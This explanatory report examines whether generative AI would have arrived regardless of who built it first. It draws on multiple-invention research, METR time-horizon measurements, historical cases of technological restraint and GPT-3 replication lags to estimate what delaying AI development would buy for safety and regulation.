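# Would generative AI have arrived regardless, and what does delaying it buy for safety and regulation?

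## What does it mean to say that generative AI would have arrived regardless?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Developers make it by training a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, on enormous collections of human-made material until it gets good at producing similar material. "Capabilities" means what an AI system can do, as distinct from how safe or well governed it is. "The frontier" means the most capable systems at a given time, and also the companies that build them. In late 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the general capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, but neither did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of compute,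 meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run their models.

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel and so makes good use of large numbers of chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer trained on a large slice of the public web, followed in 2020 and could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples. Image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes as the company's first "reasoning model", meaning a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. By 2026 AI companies were using agents, models that operate tools and work through long tasks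 by themselves, to help build the next models, though humans remained central to the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

People who build generative AI often say that someone else would have built it anyway. If that is right, a company that holds back gives up its place in the field and changes little else. But the claim is ambiguous, and people who agree with it may mean quite different things.

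### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" can mean any of these:

1. The technology would have come at some time. Given computers, digitised text and enough people trying, somebody would eventually have made a machine that writes.
2. It would have come by about this date. Run history again from 2010, and something like ChatGPT still turns up in the early 2020s.
3. It would have come in this form: a general-purpose chatbot, built on a transformer, that a few companies rent out to everyone. One can imagine other forms, such as a collection of narrow tools for translation and drawing, or a system that its makers kept inside their laboratories.
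4. It would have come whatever any one actor did. Take away OpenAI, or Google, or one particular researcher, and someone else fills the place.

The first claim needs almost no evidence, so it is easy to agree with but not very useful. Supporting the second requires a history of how such inventions happen, and supporting the fourth requires evidence of another developer that was close behind. Even if the fourth claim is true of each developer, it may be false of the developers as a group. Generative AI might still have arrived if any one of five companies had been missing, but not if all five had.

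In *On Inevitability*, the essayist Fernando Borretti (2026) argues that believing a technology will arrive eventually does not settle whether to build it now. He is writing about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the same reasoning applies to the claim that generative AI would have arrived regardless. The word "inevitable", he points out, covers the entire future of humanity, and almost anything will happen over that long a period. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense because of thermodynamics, but nobody treats that as a reason to bring it about now. Similarly, someone can accept that humans will probably not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now without accepting that we should build their successors today. Nor does eventual arrival tell us whether one company's refusal to build would matter, since that refusal could delay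 the technology by a week or by a century.

Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. This helps a good deal because it turns the first claim into something like the second and makes it possible to prove the claim wrong.

He argues that superintelligence is not inevitable within five or ten years either, asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" His evidence is more mixed than he allows. He counts two real frontier companies, both in the same city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. The few people able to do the work keep moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that only the United States and China are competing, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons and even North Korea built them.

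Borretti's argument is a good one for thinking that governments could halt frontier AI development if they chose to, because they would have few companies to deal with, but it is much weaker as an argument that any single company matters. He describes the companies adopting the same methods over the same years, from larger training runs on text to today's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Companies that share staff, ideas and methods to that degree seem to be good substitutes for one another. His facts are therefore consistent with a regulator being able to halt progress even if a single developer that stepped aside could barely slow it. They also describe the industry in 2026, whereas a frontier model in 2020 cost a tiny fraction of today's sums, so more organisations could have paid for one.

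His answer to the economic argument has a similar limit. The argument is that nobody would pass up a technology worth a trillion dollars, and he replies that rich societies have given up valuable technologies before, nuclear power above all. But nuclear power did arrive, and hundreds of reactors run today. Regulation and public opposition changed how many there are, where they are and when they opened. The example therefore counts against the second and third claims but not the first.

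### Counting the months

Asking how much later generative AI would have come is more useful than asking whether it would have. The counterfactual delay of an actor or a decision is how much later something would have happened without that actor or decision. If a firm launches a product in 2022, and the first comparable product would have appeared in 2024 without that firm, the firm's counterfactual delay is two years. In these terms, the first claim is that the delay is finite, and Borretti's n is its upper limit. The fourth claim is that the delay is short whichever single actor one removes. Nobody can observe a counterfactual delay, because history happened only once, so every estimate relies on indirect evidence, such as how close competitors were to the same result.

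The same idea applies to the future, where the decision in question is usually to slow down. Later arrival does not protect anyone by itself, but it helps if something useful is finished in the meantime. The accounting that follows is this report's own, and none of the works cited here uses it in this form.

The preparation gap is the time from when a dangerous capability arrives to when a safeguard against it, such as a technical defence or a law, is ready. If the gap is ten months, the capability exists for ten months without the safeguard. The gap is negative if the safeguard is ready first.

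Now somebody attempts a delay of *d* months. Two things move:

- The capability arrives *p* × *d* months later. The number *p* is the pass-through, the share of the attempted delay that shows up as later arrival. If competitors carry on regardless, *p* is close to 0. If everybody stops and nobody makes up the lost time afterwards, it is 1.
- The safeguard is ready *r* × *d* months later. It may slip because researchers need the newest models in order to study them, or because legislators relax when the danger looks further off.

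The gap therefore narrows by (*p* − *r*) × *d* months.

In an invented example, a developer attempts a 12-month delay, with *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25. The capability arrives 6 months later than it would have (12 × 0.5), and the safeguard arrives 3 months later (12 × 0.25). The attempted 12-month delay therefore narrows the gap between them by 3 months, from 10 months to 7.

Small changes in *p* and *r* matter a lot. If *p* is also 0.25, a one-year delay doesn't narrow the gap, and if *r* is larger than *p*, the delay leaves the world less prepared than it would have been without one. But if the developer moves staff from building models to building defences, the safeguard may be ready earlier than planned, which makes *r* negative. With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at −0.25, a one-year delay narrows the gap by 9 months, though it delays the capability by only 6.

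The product *p* × *d* is the counterfactual delay of the decision to slow down. Whether "someone else would build it anyway" is a question about *p*, and answering it does not settle *r*. Both fractions depend on who is delaying, for how long and at what stage, so a two-year delay may have a different pass-through from a two-week delay. The formula also does not measure how bad each month of the gap would be.

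### A yardstick for speed

How much a month matters depends on how fast AI capabilities are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It describes what a model can do by how long the same tasks take people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is an average of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI takes, which is usually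 much less time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model completes every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee's rounded time horizons are 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats a more recent figure of four months from MIT Technology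 Review. Lee's numbers roughly agree with that figure, since the horizon doubled slightly more than twice in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a one-year delay leaves it at one-eighth of what it would otherwise have been. For example, the world would have a model with a 2-hour horizon instead of a 16-hour one. At the older, slower pace, a one-year delay would reduce the horizon by a much smaller factor.

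| Capability arrives later by | Horizon lower by a factor of (doubling every 4 months) | Horizon lower by a factor of (doubling every 7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |

The table lists delays in arrival, after pass-through. In the invented example above, the developer attempted a twelve-month delay but achieved only six months, so the third row applies and the factor is 2.8 instead of 8. The table also assumes a steady doubling time. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same, would shorten it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

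Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that equal factors add equal difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption held up fairly well, which gives some support for applying the factor of eight to today's models, because their horizons on these tasks run to hours.

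The bigger problem is that METR ran short of hard tasks at the top of the scale. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from about 5 hours to 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for many of the long tasks are guessed, not measured. If the figure doubles every four months, going from 5 hours to 66 takes more than fourteen months, so a single measurement this uncertain could not show whether a year-long delay had happened. Choices in the analysis also affect the results. METR (2026) found in March that fixing one modelling mistake cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%,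 equivalent to five or six weeks of progress at the same pace. Since May METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of the coverage, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models' main weakness is judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

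Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's measure is misleading. He uses a stricter version, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. On METR's tasks, that was about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a strong model of early 2026. For real work inside AI companies, he estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and it grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. METR concedes much of the criticism about real work, since its tasks are self-contained and scored by computer, and models do worse on messier work. Whether growth is slower matters more for delay, because the value of a month depends almost entirely on the growth rate, not the starting level. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains,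 at different absolute levels, while Naam's series covers a few months at one company. Until longer records of real work exist, the factor of eight is a fair estimate for software tasks that a computer can check, and quite possibly too high for other work.

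## Do inventions get made at about the same time whoever makes them?

One argument that generative AI would have arrived at about the same time anyway comes from the history of other inventions. Many important inventions were made by two or more people who worked independently and finished close together. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours in 1876, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed for patents on integrated circuits in 1959. Sociologists call these cases "multiples", and they call a discovery that only one person or team made a "singleton". If most inventions are multiples, removing one inventor causes little delay.

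### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of independent inventions in a paper called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* counts 148 cases on the list, and Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* adds that in most of them the inventions came within the same decade. A decade is a short gap in the history of science, but it is longer than the nine years the transformer has existed.

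Ogburn and Thomas's list doesn't show how common it is for more than one person to make the same invention independently. They collected cases that fitted and didn't count inventions with only one maker, so their 148 could be most of the important inventions in history or a small fraction of them.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have been made only once (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Merton had 264 cases, again with no total to compare them to.

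The words "in principle" make Merton's hypothesis very hard to refute. Rivals usually stop working on a discovery once someone publishes it, so a discovery made only once might have been made again if it hadn't been published. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

Merton was more careful two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders keep reducing the number of people working on a problem, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought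 that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries. On that view, a scientist can be replaceable and still bring a discovery forward by years.

### How often a discovery has a twin

Estimating a rate requires a full set of discoveries, including those that nobody duplicated. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts.

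The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had unusually good data from structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, a team normally deposits it in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. From these deposits, Hill and Stein could see when two teams were independently working on the same protein or a closely related one. They found that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

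An older survey gives a similar figure. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Of these, 63% said they had been beaten at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes the average project is half finished, so he doubles the 1.2% to get a roughly 2.5% chance of being beaten on any one project.

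Michaël Bikard used a different method to look for "idea twins" in biomedicine. He searched for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, which probably means they are crediting both papers with the same idea. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers. That is under 0.1% of papers, but the method misses many twins because it requires both papers to have at least five citations and enough of the citing papers to be available in full text. On this evidence, Clancy thinks the true rate is still probably well below 3%.

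The lowest estimate of how often people independently make the same invention comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, so the patent office had to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every decision involved inventors who had independently made the same invention, this happened for only about 0.02% of successful applications.

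Clancy then asks how long an idea would wait if its discoverer dropped it. Suppose that in each year there is a probability *q* that someone else publishes the idea. The probability that nobody has published it after *n* years is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The same formula also gives the point at which the odds become even, which is a rough median for the counterfactual delay:

| Chance each year that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has made it after 20 years | Odds become even after |
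|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 1 year |

At the measured rates of 2% to 3%, most discoveries would probably not be made by anyone else for decades. This assumes that *q* stays constant, which is doubtful, as Clancy says. *q* might rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they lose interest in the question.

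The measured rates also cover all discoveries, and few people are looking for the average one. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information that scientists had before starting work. Proteins with higher predicted citations drew many more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy uses 10% to illustrate what the yearly chance might be for an important discovery, but he did not measure it.

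So the chance that someone else independently has the same idea at about the same time depends heavily on whether people can see in advance that it will matter. Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are working on them and the field may miss them for a long time. For generative AI, it therefore matters how many researchers expected larger language models to be worth the money before OpenAI showed that they were.

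### What counts as the same invention

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, measured the rate of multiple invention among important inventions only. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for other inventors. For 105 (55%) he found some kind of independent second effort, and for 72 (38%) he found one that succeeded or came close. He saw no clear change in the overall rate over the period, and little difference between kinds of invention such as electrical, chemical and medical.

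These rates are far higher than any in Clancy's review, as one would expect if important problems attract more people. They are still well short of Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented "almost all" significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter found no second effort of any kind for 85 of his 190, although some second efforts may have left no record.

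His 55% also depends on a generous definition, which includes cases where somebody merely described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The transistor counts as a multiple because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of his time. His patent shows only that more than one person could have the idea, which is weaker than showing that someone else would have had a working transistor by 1950. The 38% with a second success or near-success is the better figure for estimating delay, although it doesn't measure how many years separated the two.

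It can also be hard to tell whether inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began after reverse-engineering a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to exclude copying of this kind but admits that he won't always have succeeded.

A loose definition also weakens the largest study. Li and colleagues used citations among 40 million journal articles to look for papers that displaced an older one. They scored each paper with the disruption index:

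*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. *D* is high when later authors cite the new paper instead of the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with high *D* and treated any that displaced the same older paper as versions of one discovery. They found many such groups and concluded that breakthroughs tend to be made more than once.

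Li and colleagues give one good example: Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing soon afterwards independently recast Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. They also cite the double helix, which they credit to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they finished their model, so the two papers were hardly independent. Displacing the same older paper doesn't by itself show that two papers solved the same problem, or that they did so within a few years of each other. Li and colleagues also think that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when breakthroughs happen, and the length of a counterfactual delay depends on that timing.

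### Inventions that came late

An invention can have several independent makers and still arrive long after it became possible. (Roughly) Daily, drawing on Potter, relays the laser historian Joan Bromberg's observation that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes combined them. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were independently working on the same device in Moscow at about the same time as Townes. The maser could presumably have come much earlier if someone had thought of it.

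To find out how common such waits are, Potter asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became feasible. In the results that (Roughly) Daily reproduces, 64% appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date. Counting from the date at which the invention would have been straightforward, 90% appeared within 50 years and more than half within about ten. This is weak evidence, since Claude's training data presumably included the actual dates, which may have biased its estimates toward them. Even if the estimates are right, a ten-year wait would be very long in AI, though it is short in the history of steam power.

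Kelly (2010) suggests that if inventions converge, replaying history should produce a very similar sequence of them every time. Wars are the closest thing to a replay, because they separate scientists who would otherwise read each other's work. Clancy reports that during the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics grew less similar with each year of the war.

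Mathematics during the Cold War shows the same thing over a longer period. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. But Borjas and Doran found that the collapse of the Soviet Union did not much change how many papers mathematicians published or how often others cited them. One explanation is that both sides already had the most important results, having either found them separately or learned them across the Iron Curtain. Clancy concludes that if history were replayed, the main ideas of science and technology would probably reappear, but not the details. That supports the claim that something like generative AI would have arrived anyway, but gives much less support to the claim that it would have been a chatbot built on a transformer.

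### Competition and technological determinism

An invention changes little until people build it at scale and use it. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, defends a version of the view and proposes a mechanism for it, which he calls military-economic adaptationism.

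The mechanism is selection. States and firms try different technologies and different ways of organising people around them. Some give their users a military or economic advantage. Those users then conquer, outsell or outgrow their rivals, or the rivals copy them to avoid this. A state can refuse a useful technology, but it loses power relative to states that adopt it. Over time, useful technologies spread even if nobody wanted the overall result.

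Dafoe does not think this holds everywhere. It depends mainly on scale. Selection has time to work across many competing states over long periods, and individual decisions tend to average out. Within one organisation over a few years, particular people's choices matter far more, and historians who emphasise those choices are usually right. The competition also has to be real. Tokugawa Japan faced little foreign threat for more than two centuries and let its firearms fall behind Europe's. After American warships arrived in 1853, it began buying modern weapons, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

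Frontier AI meets the condition about competition, since companies compete for customers and the United States and China both see military uses for it. But because of the condition about scale, Dafoe's argument mainly supports the claim that AI would arrive eventually. His theory covers centuries of competition between states, so it can't explain a difference of two years in the date of ChatGPT. The theory also suggests that restraint should be possible where a technology gives its users little advantage over others, or where the main rivals can all agree to hold back.

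### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for exceptions to the rule that people pursue any technology they expect to benefit from. A case qualifies if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because it would harm others. For each case, the researchers want to record how much value the actor gave up and why they held back. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, uses such cases to argue that slowing AI is feasible. The definition excludes technologies that firms dropped because they cost too much, and four of the best-known examples of restraint meet it only partly.

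**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They mainly worried that the experiments might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or spread DNA from tumour viruses. Scientists widely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

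The moratorium lasted about seven months. It was voluntary, though the scientists depended on public grants and knew that governments might step in. They gave up very little money, because a commercial industry hardly existed yet. Genentech, the first big company in the field, started in 1976, and its human insulin, made in bacteria, won US approval in 1982. Laboratory workers would also have been among the first victims of an accident, so the harm would not have fallen only on others. Even so, Asilomar is a useful precedent for pausing to prepare. The scientists used the time to write the safety rules, which were probably ready sooner as a result (a negative *r* in the notation of the preparation gap).

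**Human cloning.** The announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 suggested that cloning a person might be possible. President Clinton barred federal funding for it the next month, and many countries later made it a crime. Almost thirty years on, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Law and professional disapproval are only part of the reason. The technique was difficult in primates, and researchers in China did not announce the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until 2018. There is also little demand, since few people want a clone and other fertility treatments already help most people who want children.

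**Germline editing** means changing an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit. Many countries already prohibited it when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier in 2012. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists said that clinical use would be irresponsible until the safety problems were resolved and there was broad social agreement. That month the US Congress barred the federal drug regulator from considering applications for it. The restraint held for about six years after CRISPR appeared. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a year later a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment broke the moratorium but did not start a race, probably because germline editing offered little advantage. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen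 their embryos instead, and any wider benefits would take a generation to appear.

**Nuclear power.** Much more money was at stake here. The US regulator approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Safety regulation, public opposition and political decisions held nuclear power back, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. But much of the American slowdown was commercial, and that part would not meet AI Impacts' definition. Construction costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and orders had already fallen sharply before Three Mile Island. The restraint was also local, since France came to generate most of its electricity from reactors and China is still building them. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas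 instead, so they lost less than the size of the electricity market suggests.

None of the four was as lucrative as AI. Cloning and germline editing had small markets, and recombinant DNA had almost none at the time of the moratorium. Nuclear power was a big industry, but it had close substitutes and took decades to return its investment. Generative AI can earn revenue within months of a release, and the companies that build it can use each model to help develop the next. An AI company would give up a good deal more by abstaining than Berg's colleagues did. The examples are good evidence that governments and professions can hold a technology back for months or decades when its users gain little over their rivals. They are only weak evidence that the same could be done with AI. Arms-control agreements are a closer comparison for a technology that rival states want for its military value.

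AI looks easier to restrain in one respect. Berg's letter worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most of their leaders knew one another. Only a few companies develop frontier AI too, as Borretti observed, and they depend on data centres that are hard to hide. But those companies have investors who expect a return, so an appeal like Berg's would probably need to be backed by law.

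## How long would generative AI have waited without the teams that built it first?

Independent discovery is common only when many people can see that a problem matters. The history of invention therefore supports a wide range of estimates for how long generative AI would have been delayed. We can narrow that range by using the dates of particular systems to measure the replication lag, which is the time between the first system with a capability and the next team's comparable system.

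| Step | First system | Next comparable system | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | No independent one | None to measure |
| Large language model | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, finished December 2020, published December 2021 | 7 months to completion, 19 to publication |
| Text-to-image model | OpenAI's DALL-E, January 2021 | CogView, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, May 2021 | Under 5 months |
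| Much better text-to-image model | OpenAI's DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Google's Imagen, May 2022 | About 7 weeks |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1 (preview), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 4 months |

These lags are only a starting point for estimating how much later generative AI would have arrived without the first team, because the second team usually knew about the first system and had sometimes begun work before it came out.

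### The transformer

In 2017 most language software used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a passage one word at a time and keep a running summary. The chip must finish one word before starting the next, so much of its capacity sits idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the word-by-word reading and kept attention, a mechanism that lets the network compare each word in a passage with the others. The new design beat the best existing systems on a standard English-to-German translation test by more than 2 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, and it took much less time to train.

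No other team seems to have invented the transformer independently. Google published the design at once, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later. But other researchers were also trying to overcome the limits of LSTMs, which process words one at a time. Attention had existed since 2014 as an addition to LSTMs, and in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also processed words in parallel, by a different method.

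In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, says a chip running an LSTM can spend 99% of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory instead of calculating with them. He joined the team after overhearing colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs. Luck partly determined who was on the team, but anyone who ran LSTMs on modern chips had the same reason to look for an alternative.

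In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and small modern transformers and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, they estimated that LSTMs would have needed about 77 times as much. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a field that had found nothing better than LSTMs would have made up a 77-fold disadvantage in about three years. If the disadvantage was 20- to 50-fold, as an earlier estimate they cite suggests, it would have taken between two and three years.

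This estimate could be too low or too high. The largest model in the experiment had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Companies might also have increased their spending more slowly without the transformer's results to justify it, which would make the wait longer. But researchers probably wouldn't have stuck with plain LSTMs for three years when Facebook had already dropped them for translation. A delay of one to three years without the transformer seems a fair estimate, and the lower half of that range looks more likely.

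### GPT-3 and its followers

GPT-3 is the best-documented case because Ben Cottier studied how it spread. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), he spent about 500 hours on case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, and interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts.

DeepMind finished Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. A deliberate copy took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. OPT only just qualified, and Cottier later conceded that he probably should not have counted it. If OPT doesn't count, the first model that matched GPT-3 and that outside researchers could obtain was probably Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, in August 2022.

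Compute was the main obstacle for most would-be followers. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that the total, including experiments and failed attempts, was $49 million, with a possible range of $15 million to $130 million. The second obstacle was expertise. He thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 using chips that a cloud company lent it for free, and in January 2022 it finished training a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model in GPT-3's class came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

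Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the data. In Cottier's account for Rethink Priorities, they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably bigger models improve. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent before OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Google did not surpass GPT-3 until it built PaLM, which Cottier dates to about 18 months after GPT-3.

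Publication also gave followers modest practical help. Cottier estimates that the training settings in the GPT-3 paper saved a team replicating the model about 8% of its compute. OpenAI did not publish its training code, which he thinks delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. OPT's compute cost about $6 million in total, an eighth of GPT-3's, but much of that saving came from newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. News of GPT-3's abilities sped up its followers more than any of these details did.

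Overall, Cottier estimates that without the relevant papers, another developer would have taken six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. The scaling laws, which OpenAI published in January 2020, are formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more compute, data and parameters. Cottier warns that much of his data is very uncertain and that he generalises from a handful of models in one narrow field.

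### From lag to delay

A replication lag is too short as a measure of counterfactual delay when the second team copied a proven result, or simply knew that the thing could be done. It is too long when the second team had a similar system and hadn't published it. Roughly:

*counterfactual delay = lag between publications − time the second system sat unpublished + time the second team saved by knowing about the first*

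Both corrections apply to Gopher. Its paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), appeared 19 months after GPT-3's, but the model was already a year old, so the gap shrinks to 7 months. Cottier thinks DeepMind held the paper back for about nine months, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with the same interval of 1 to 18 months. That puts the counterfactual delay at 13 months, within a range of 8 to 25. He also uses six months for the whole wait without the papers. This is hard to accept as the wait for a finished model, because DeepMind took seven months even knowing about GPT-3. It makes more sense as the wait for somebody to discover the scaling laws.

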